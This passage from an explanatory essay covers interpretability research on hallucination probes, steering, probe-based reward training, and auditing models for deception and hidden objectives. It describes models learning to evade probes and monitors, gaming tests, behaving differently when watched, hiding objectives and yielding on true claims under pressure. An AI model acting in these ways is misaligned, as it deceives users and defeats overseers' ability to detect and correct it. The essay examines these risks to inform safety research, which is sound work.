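The lens also misses a lot. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper behind the announcement, calls it approximate and incomplete, partly because in its basic form it covers only concepts that fit in a single token, which excludes "the sum is near 92". The patterns it finds make up less than a tenth of the network's activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it lost almost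 all of its ability to reason in several steps.

Claude can report some of its internal processing much more accurately than the rest. Researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked to name the language, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The swap changed what Claude reported about the language but not the language it wrote in. A user who asks a chatbot how it reached an answer may therefore get a fairly accurate reply if the steps were concepts like "spider", but a description of a textbook method it didn't use if they were rough estimates like "near 92". Both replies would sound equally plausible.

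## Using a model's internals to reduce hallucinations

Reducing hallucinations is a practical test for tools that read a network's internal states. If those states differ when a model is about to make something up, a developer could use the difference to warn the user, stop the model or train it to make things up less often. Users would benefit without seeing the interpretability work themselves.

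### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

Models hallucinate partly because of the text they learn from. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to spell words it has rarely seen, but no pattern will help it work out a birthday that the text never gives. Kalai and colleagues estimate the size of this gap from the facts that appear only once. Suppose the text contains 1,000 birthday statements, and 200 of them are the only mention of that birthday. By a formula that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the text has not covered. A model that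 imitates the text closely should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every statement it learned from is true.

They also prove a more general result, by using the model as a judge. A model gives every statement a probability, so a researcher can count it as judging a statement true if the probability is above some threshold. Roughly,

share of false statements it writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misjudges

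where the statements to judge are half true and half false. A model that misjudges 10% of them will write false statements at least about 20% of the time. This holds if there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with the 364 wrong dates for every birthday, and if the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. It does not make hallucination unavoidable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates.

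Developers could teach a model to admit ignorance when they train it to be an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so developers who want high scores have a reason to let the model guess.

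### Familiar and unfamiliar names

The statistical argument does not explain why a model guesses at some questions and declines others. Lindsey and colleagues found part of the reason by tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal paths. Features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when someone asks Claude a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. Claude therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they artificially activated the familiar-name features, Claude claimed that Batkin played chess.

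The mechanism can also fail on its own when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that his name was familiar enough to switch off the refusal, and the model then produced a plausible title.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found something similar in three smaller open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an internal state down into a short list of active features. The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Then they looked for features that were active almost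 only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories.

The researchers found features for both known and unknown names. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on "Michael Joordan". The film *12 Angry Men* activated the known-name feature, and the invented *20 Angry Men* activated the unknown-name feature. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the parts of the network that look up facts about a name attended less to the name.

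A model can recognise a name without having the fact needed to answer a question about it, so these features can't catch every hallucination. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also looked for a feature that predicts wrong answers, using only questions the model did not refuse. In Gemma 2B, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2, the best feature had an AUC (the ranking score from the pneumonia study) of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance.

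Some false statements may leave no internal sign that they are false. *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025) points out that models also make mistakes by relying on shortcuts and misleading associations learned in the same training that produces right answers. If a model reaches a wrong answer the same way it reaches right ones, a probe has little to detect.

A model's internal states can also contain a warning that doesn't affect its answer. An online post about Llama 3.1 8B, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, reports that the model represents whether a question is answerable separately from whether it will decline to answer. If so, a developer could use that information to reduce hallucinations by reading it, strengthening it while the model runs, or training on it.

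### Flagging doubtful claims as the model writes

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score each word for the risk that it belongs to an invented name, date or citation. They asked models for long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web and labelled each name, date and citation in the answers as supported or not. The researchers trained the probes to predict these labels from the model's internal states. Once trained, a probe needs no web search and works while the model is still writing.

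They compared the probes with several measures of uncertainty. One of these, semantic entropy, has the model answer the same question several times and checks how far the answers agree in meaning. The table shows AUCs for two Llama models. The last column gives results after the researchers also made small changes to the model itself to make its states easier to read.

| Task and model | Agreement among answers | Simple probe | Probe with adjusted model |
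|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, 70B | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, 70B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions, 70B | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Long factual answers, 8B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Trivia questions, 8B | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage is clearest on long answers, which are also closest to ordinary chatbot use. On short trivia questions with the small model, the simple probe was barely better than checking agreement and worse than a plain measure of how spread out the model's next-word probabilities were (0.94).

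The labels behind these figures are imperfect. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged details as false.

The best probe for the 70B model caught only 72% of the false details in long factual answers, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the true ones. Suppose an answer contains 100 names and dates, of which 20 are false. The probe would flag about 14 of the false ones and eight true ones, which is a useful warning. If only five were false, it would flag about four of them and nine or ten true ones, so most warnings would be mistaken. Probes therefore become less useful as models make fewer errors, unless the probes also become more accurate.

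Obeso and colleagues also had the system stop and say "I don't know" whenever a probe's score exceeded a threshold. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the 70B Llama model without the probe attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of its attempts right. Lower thresholds made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They say this makes the method impractical for now.

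The probes worked almost as well on text by other models. When a probe for one model was applied to another model's answers, its AUC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers, and larger models made better detectors. The detecting model had not generated these answers, so the probe relied on the internal states that model formed while processing the text, which may reflect its own knowledge of the subject. Such a probe can find false claims without showing what led the other model to write them, so its success is weak evidence that it detects the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text.

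### Steering a model away from invention

Steering changes a feature directly, so it doesn't need a separate step to stop or correct the model. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about unknown names, with 100 questions in each category, and counted refusals. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model refused almost every time. As a baseline, they also strengthened ten random features. When they altered the model so that it could no longer represent the unknown-name feature, refusals fell sharply, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature when it declines to answer.

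This intervention works poorly as a fix for hallucination because it also makes the model refuse questions it can answer. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The experiment counted refusals only on questions about unknown names, so it does not show how many good answers the intervention would prevent.

Steering was also uneven. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. Steering required a push about twice the size of the internal state it was changing. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in the 2B model, and all three are small by current standards. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had similarly unreliable results when they tried to change a rhyme Claude had planned. Steering is more convincing as a way to test what a feature does than as a safeguard in a product.

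### Training on a model's own signals

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and a reward strengthens the ones that score well. Scoring is straightforward in mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but for a biography someone has to look up each fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to provide the reward instead. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells a platform for designing models with the help of interpretability, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

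The study used Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The model first wrote long answers to about 20,000 factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, then picked out roughly five million checkable claims from the answers and searched the web for each. It found 65.5% supported and 22.9% not supported, and could not settle the rest.

The researchers trained four probes on these data. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and another estimates the chance that the claim is false. If the estimate reaches 70%, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct the claim. The other two probes score the reply, one for corrections and one for retractions.

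During training, Gemma wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim, and the probes' scores served as rewards. The original Gemma also judged whether each reply was readable and specific, because a probe for truth wouldn't necessarily penalise gibberish. After 360 training rounds, the researchers tested the system on 999 new questions. Gemma again wrote 32 replies to each flagged claim. The system used the probes to pick one and inserted it into the answer, and Gemma continued writing from there.

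The researchers estimate that web searches by Gemini would have cost at least $344,064 for the first 300 rounds, compared with about $3,818 for the probes. The probe figure excludes the cost of the Gemini labels the probes depend on.

### What the 58% includes

Prasad and colleagues report that hallucinations fell by 58%. The table breaks this down, using averages calculated from their three runs. Before training, each answer contained about 64 checkable claims.

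| Setting | False claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Trained Gemma, with nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained Gemma, with replies inserted as it writes | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after allowing for claims the replies repaired or spoiled | 7.4 | 58% |

Without the probes, the trained model would therefore hallucinate only about 10% less. Another 35 points come from inserting replies into the text, because an early correction keeps the model from building on a mistake and seems to make it more careful afterwards. The last 13 points come from the replies themselves, and the researchers count a retraction as a repair. For example, after an invented citation the model might add that it is not familiar with the paper and that the reader should check it. This warns the reader but leaves the invented citation in the text.

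Much of the gain needs no training. The original Gemma, with the same probes and its own replies inserted, had about 31% fewer hallucinations. Ordinary training on the graded examples behind the probes, without reinforcement learning, raised the reduction to 39.4% in a single run. Training on the probes' rewards did substantially better than either, although most of the benefit still depended on keeping the probes running.

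The probes caught 56% of the false claims that the trained model wrote in this setup. The model corrected 22% of those, retracted 36% and handled 42% badly. It also backed down almost every time a probe flagged a true claim by mistake, which happened about once per answer. The original model had stood by 29–44% of such claims, depending on the run. The trained model probably backed down more because training did not reward keeping a claim. A user who challenges a correct answer would want the model to defend it, but this training gave it practice in backing down. The 58% figure accounts for the true claims spoiled this way.

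In about 3% of answers, a bad retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. For example, when asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model first made a sound correction but later wrote that it was not familiar with any such case. It then kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

The same kind of Gemini pipeline that produced the training labels also graded the results, so a mistake that Gemini makes consistently would count as a success. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but they chose both the grader and the people who audited it, so an outside team with its own fact-checkers would provide stronger evidence. Goodfire's announcement of the work, *Features as Rewards*, claims "no degradation on standard benchmarks". That is nearly right, though the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge,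 fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Its other scores changed by a point or less.

Another experiment tested whether the probes provide information that the system could not get by asking the model. The researchers had the original Gemma write up to 256 replies to each flagged claim. With a single reply, it properly repaired about 17% of the false claims. Choosing among 256 replies raised this to 34% when the probes chose, but to only 22% when Gemma chose by scoring each reply in writing. This supports the idea that a model's internal states contain information that it does not express when asked. However, the probes had an advantage because they were trained on hundreds of thousands of graded replies, and Gemma had no such training in scoring replies.

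### The risk of teaching a model to escape

Training on a detector's signal can make the detector unreliable. Suppose training penalises a model whenever a probe of its internal states finds a sign of falsehood. The model could learn to tell the truth, or to represent its falsehoods in a way the probe doesn't recognise. The second outcome would look like success in every measurement that used the probe. Baker and colleagues saw the same kind of evasion when they rewarded reasoning traces that looked harmless.

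Goodfire answers that its setup blocks this route. During training, the reward probes read the states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can therefore affect its reward only through the text it writes, not by rearranging its own states.

The evidence so far supports Goodfire. The reward probes chose replies equally well whether they read the states of the frozen copy or those of the trained model, so training had not made those states unreadable. The probes that look for false claims also worked about as well after training, catching about 62% of the original model's false claims and about 61% of the trained model's when nothing was inserted into the text. Gemini's checks show that the model's replies improved, so the model did not only learn to score well on the probes.

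Even with a frozen copy, the trained model could learn to write false text that looks true to that copy. Prasad and colleagues limited this by requiring natural and specific replies, but they concede that the safeguard might fail in training longer than their 360 rounds.

The risk also depends on what the probe detects. If a model learned to evade a probe for false birthdays, people could still catch the errors by looking up the dates, but there might be no independent way to catch a model that had learned to evade a probe for deception. Success with hallucinations is therefore limited evidence that training on internal signals would be safe for other behaviors.

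### Methods that do not look inside

All the probes above learned from a method that doesn't use interpretability, in which a capable model searches the web and compares each claim with what it finds. Developers could use that method directly, by checking an answer after the model writes it or by letting the model search first. The main drawback is cost. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches. Search also helps only if it finds the answer. When it doesn't, training a model to pass right-or-wrong tests still encourages it to guess. A company might sensibly use probes to find doubtful claims and search only for those. Unlike a probe, search gives users a source they can read, although most participants in the earlier experiments seldom opened one.

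Rewarding abstention addresses the incentive. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence level *t* in their instructions and award one point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and minus *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering, so it should abstain, whereas under right-or-wrong marking it would gain 0.8.

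The proposal works only if a model's confidence roughly matches its accuracy and the people who run influential tests adopt it. But developers can train models to abstain without waiting for the tests to change. As Ferrando and colleagues note, Google reported that Gemma 2 became more factually accurate when its training included examples that encourage refusals. The unknown-name feature was already in the model before that stage of training, which suggests that the training connected an existing signal to refusal without Google needing to find the feature.

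Checking whether repeated answers agree needs even less, since any user can ask a question again in a new conversation. It would have exposed the guesses about Kalai's birthday, because DeepSeek gave three different dates. It fails when a model makes the same mistake each time. The same model answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts when asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and a user who saw mostly one of those numbers might have taken it as correct. Repeating answers also multiplies the computation, and on long texts the method did much worse than probes.

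Developers can reduce hallucinations without interpretability, and the methods that give the strongest reason to think an answer is correct rely on outside evidence. Probes are most useful where checking everything would be too slow or expensive. Interpretability research has also helped explain why models guess, which may lead to better training. None of the work on probes, steering or rewards compares the best current version of each approach on the same large model, so it is hard to say which would reduce hallucinations most for a given cost.

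### Fewer false claims and users' trust

Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations undermine trust, which is plausible, but their evidence concerns statistics and scoring, not users. The experiments with probes, steering and rewards did not measure trust either. Software or other models graded the answers, with some human checks on the labels. The results can show that a system deserves more trust, but not that people would trust it more.

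Users rarely check claims, so many would never learn that an answer contained seven false claims instead of 17. Visible corrections could lower trust in a more accurate system. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, people accepted fewer answers when the reasoning ended with an admission of doubt.

Corrections could also raise trust for a bad reason. Many of the replies that Goodfire's system inserts begin with a phrase such as "actually, let me check that". A probe has flagged the claim, and Gemma writes a new statement from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. A reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the facts had been checked.

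Jacovi and colleagues' test for warranted trust would fit this case well. Researchers could give one group answers from the original Gemma and another group answers from the improved system, then measure whether the second group relies more on the answers it receives.

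## Whether interpretability is a component of alignment

Probes that catch invented birthdays make a chatbot more accurate. Some researchers hope that similar tools could also reveal whether a model is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its developers and users intend. This matters for trust because a misaligned system might do well on everything people can check while pursuing a different goal. Researchers disagree about whether interpretability is part of alignment, a way of checking it, or a tool that alignment doesn't need.

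### Aligned but opaque, readable but misaligned

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji et al.) lists interpretability as one of four aims of alignment. The others are robustness (working properly in unusual conditions), controllability (letting people direct and correct the system) and ethicality (respecting human values). On this view, making a model easier to understand makes it better aligned, even if its behaviour does not change.

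If alignment means pursuing what people intend, a system can be aligned without being interpretable. For example, a large neural network might always handle customer complaints as the company and its customers would want, although nobody can say how. A system can also be interpretable without being aligned. The company could write a short list of rules to reduce the number of open complaints, including one that closes any complaint that has gone a week without a reply. Anyone can read that rule, but it defeats the purpose, because the company and its customers wanted the problems solved.

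The example assumes that the network always behaves well, but a real company would know only that it had behaved well so far. With the rule list, an employee could spot the bad rule before it closed any complaints. So interpretability fits better as part of the work of alignment, which includes checking how systems behave, than as part of what it means for a system to be aligned.

Ji and colleagues' list makes more sense where people want reasons as well as results. If a customer is entitled to know why a company rejected her complaint, a system that cannot give the true reason fails to do something its users want. Vredenburgh's argument about employers and courts covers many such cases. But the company can often give her that reason without reading the network's internal states, as with the explanations EU law requires.

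### A scan for models

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a prominent case for interpretability as a check in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He argues that many of the risks of AI come from opacity. Developers cannot predict harmful behaviour if they do not understand what produces it, and they can find a jailbreak (a prompt that bypasses a model's rules) only by trying prompts until one works.

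Deception is the hardest case for behavioural tests, since a deceptive model would try to pass them. Amodei compares such tests to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but isn't reliable. He wrote that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking by models in truly real-world settings, because nobody could catch a model thinking deceitful thoughts.

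Models' behaviour has since revealed more than Amodei's argument suggests. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, attributes several recent incidents, including the false tip to police, to models trying to get higher scores on tests. But Booth also reports that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching. Amodei's argument still applies to a model that hides its intentions well, and the known incidents may be the ones that were easy to see.

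Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

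A tool could meet Amodei's goal of detecting most model problems and still miss deception, the failure that worries him most, if deception were the hardest to find. He wrote that Anthropic's researchers had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. By that estimate, they had found about 3% at most. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability tools were ready.

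### Looking for a planted flaw

Amodei describes an Anthropic experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies.

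The result is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access to the model, but weaker evidence that they need interpretability. The successful teams could read the training data as well as the internal states, and people can search training data for suspicious documents without knowing anything about the network. The teams also tried to provoke the model into revealing itself. To isolate the value of interpretability, the researchers would have needed to compare teams that had the same data and differed only in whether they could examine the network's internal states.

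The teams also knew there was something to find. An auditor who examines a model before release does not know whether there is, and has to decide when to stop looking. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may have no hidden objective, or the auditor may have missed one.

Developers already use simpler tools on their products. Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails, which flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, uses Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet's awareness of being tested as the main example in his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers can look for the internal pattern that goes with recognising a test, suppress it by steering, and see whether the model behaves worse. Nanda says simple steering was more effective than more complex methods.

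This use of interpretability addresses the weakness of behavioural tests. The researchers still judge the model by what it does, and change its internal states only to make the test more informative. They do not need a full account of the network, which is one reason Nanda's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to work it can check on current ones.

### One defence among several

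Nanda had explained his doubts about the larger ambition some months earlier, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). He used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards, because a model can fake what it writes much more easily than its internal processing. He first presented the post as a reply to Amodei, then added a correction saying that Amodei had not explicitly made such a strong claim.

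Nanda now thinks that people who argue for interpretability because behavioural tests are flawed overlook equally deep flaws in interpretability. The tools make errors, and a network represents many concepts in overlapping ways that are hard to separate. Researchers can find evidence of deception in a network, but to show that a network is not deceptive, they would have to know that they had missed nothing.

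One reader replied that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another answered that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the small parts of a model that researchers try to explain. Nanda was not sure that even 99.9% would be enough, since many pieces that make sense individually could combine into something unexpected.

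He suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will achieve that for systems much cleverer than people. He still wants to use interpretability because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods. For example, behavioural tests that miss 20% of misaligned models and a check of internal states that misses 50% would together miss only 10% if they failed independently. They would still miss 20% if the check caught only models that the tests also caught.

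By the same arithmetic, catching 99.9% of misaligned models is a distant goal. If every method missed 20% of them, it would take five fully independent methods, and methods that all study the same model are unlikely to be fully independent.

Nanda lists several ways to strengthen tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs. Investigators can ask many copies of a model the same question and look for inconsistencies, since the copies cannot coordinate their answers. They can also set traps that invite the model to reveal its intentions, or edit its reasoning trace so that it appears to have concluded that nobody is testing it. For systems that are dangerous but not yet far beyond human ability, he would probably try monitoring reasoning traces before interpretability.

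Some readers of the post were less confident in these methods. One, who works on containing untrustworthy AI, expected that future models might reason in ways that leave no readable trace. Another pointed out that companies train their products heavily to sound friendly, which might make a commercial model's statements about itself less reliable than those of models built for experiments. In that case, a model's internal states could be better evidence than its statements, though training can also make those states harder to read, as the debate over using probes as a reward showed.

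Nanda said he was not very confident that human researchers would never make interpretability truly reliable, and that he could not predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

### Working up from neurons or down from behaviour

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical than Nanda about mechanistic interpretability. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that tracing a model's behaviour to particular neurons and connections is like forecasting the weather by following every molecule in the air. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture what they do, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short summary would also leave out the unusual cases, where the risks often are.

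This is a good argument against expecting a complete account that people could understand. An auditor may need much less, such as whether a model represents its situation as a test. The answer can fit in a paragraph and need not summarise the weights. The argument is stronger against Amodei's scan, which is meant to find problems nobody has thought to ask about.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also criticise the field's record. Researchers long used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter to a model's decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when researchers set parts of the model to random values, so the maps could not have shown what it had learned. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) did a single task, and the parts they identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.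 Sparse autoencoders, the networks Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for familiar names, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

Some critics conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Later work has weakened that claim. Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal states to find the faulty training examples behind its replies in Russian. This is one case, and the researchers might have found the examples anyway, but it is a practical return.

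Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models. They recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or suppresses them. They say it has made models more honest and harder to attack, though some of this work is Hendrycks's own. Probes and steering also work with such patterns, so he and Hiscott accept much of what others call interpretability. Nanda has moved in a similar direction. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

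### Neurons with one job

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the bottom-up approach is more promising than its critics and many of its supporters had thought. He reconsidered a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers, including Cammarata, had taken it as evidence of superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. If networks do this, studying a single neuron reveals little.

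Cammarata now thinks that the neuron detects a V shape found in both a cat's pointed face and a car seen from the front at an angle. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he clarified in a later revision that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V in common.

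He thinks most of the remaining mixtures began as one concept and grew to include related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

The main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They are counts of neuron "poles", roughly the two directions in which a neuron can respond.

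| Model | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that researchers could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026, sample of 500 | Neurons with one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles with two related jobs | about 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Poles not yet understood | about 2–4% |

The table's figures of 1.7% and 90% can't be read as a rise because they come from different models, tools and standards, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything*. The two figures for GPT-2 XL are a better comparison because the model is the same. If the 500 neurons were a random sample, the sampling error would be only about four percentage points either way. Deciding what counts as one meaning introduces much more uncertainty. Cammarata says the share depends on how far researchers consider a neuron's weak responses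 and how closely related two jobs must be to count as one. He describes the figures as a rough indication, not a precise measure.

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks Cammarata's standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning is too loose, and that several of the example neurons still look like mixtures. He also objects, the Hindustan Times reports, that neurons act in combination, so even if every label were right, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could contribute to a dangerous plan when active together with one for socks.

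GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion pairs, and a plan could involve a combination of hundreds of neurons. Most combinations will never matter, but an auditor looking for deception does not know which ones will.

This helps reconcile Cammarata's 90% with an estimate from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center in the same debate. Hilton estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A person could know what nine tenths of the words in a contract mean and still not know what it commits them to. Knowing the words would still help a great deal, and Cammarata expects each neuron researchers understand to make its neighbours easier to understand.

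He also thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than isolating "deception", because deceptive behaviour probably has several components that researchers will not recognise until they look. If he is right, auditors could one day look for problems they had not named in advance, as the pneumonia researchers needed to. But he calls his essay a working hypothesis, and Goodfire sells interpretability tools. Chris Potts of Stanford University, whom Newsroom America also cites, considers the hypothesis little more than a hunch.

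### Auditors between users and the network

Even if every neuron had a correct label, few users would read the labels. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash will benefit from interpretability only if a specialist uses it to find a problem that someone then fixes, or if the specialist's report gives the user good reason to rely on the answer. The user doesn't need to know that interpretability exists in the first case, but has to trust the specialist in the second.

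OpenAI's programme for outside assessors is an early test of this arrangement. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements with four organisations. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Only Goodfire was engaged specifically to analyse models' internals. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Even in an audit mainly about alignment, then, interpretability is one source of evidence among several.

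Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make models safer. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns as the work goes on. Users may benefit from better models, but they will have little evidence to judge them by. Apollo has agreed to publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the cuts affect its conclusions.

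Critics say the access is too narrow. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can see OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments.

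These limits matter less for interpretability than for other parts of an audit, because Goodfire can study a network without reading anyone's messages. But employees may know which model behaved strangely during training, and a researcher with millions of features to examine needs to know where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in the NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

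Auditors also need to be independent. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire before the programme began. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that the talks ended without a deal, that Anthropic had invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, and that Goodfire hopes to sell its technology to several developers. A company with one AI developer as an investor and another as a possible buyer has reasons to stay on good terms with both, although none of this shows that Goodfire would hide a bad result, and refusing the sale may have protected its independence.

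An audit of a model's internals gives users good reason to trust the model only if the methods can find its problems, the auditors examine the version people use and are free to report what they find, and the developer acts on their findings. Developers replace models often, so an assessment that takes months may describe an older version. Under its six-week agreement, Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public might not hear about problems in those models.

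These conditions depend on one another. If each of the four instead had an independent 90% chance of holding, all of them would hold only about 66% of the time. A user who knew nothing else would have reason to give the auditor's approval some weight, but not to treat it as conclusive.

Users cannot check most of this themselves, but they can look for signs that an auditor would report bad news. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which publicly described the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, is one such sign. Apollo's agreement may provide others. Apollo must either independently confirm information from employees or get a formal statement from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.
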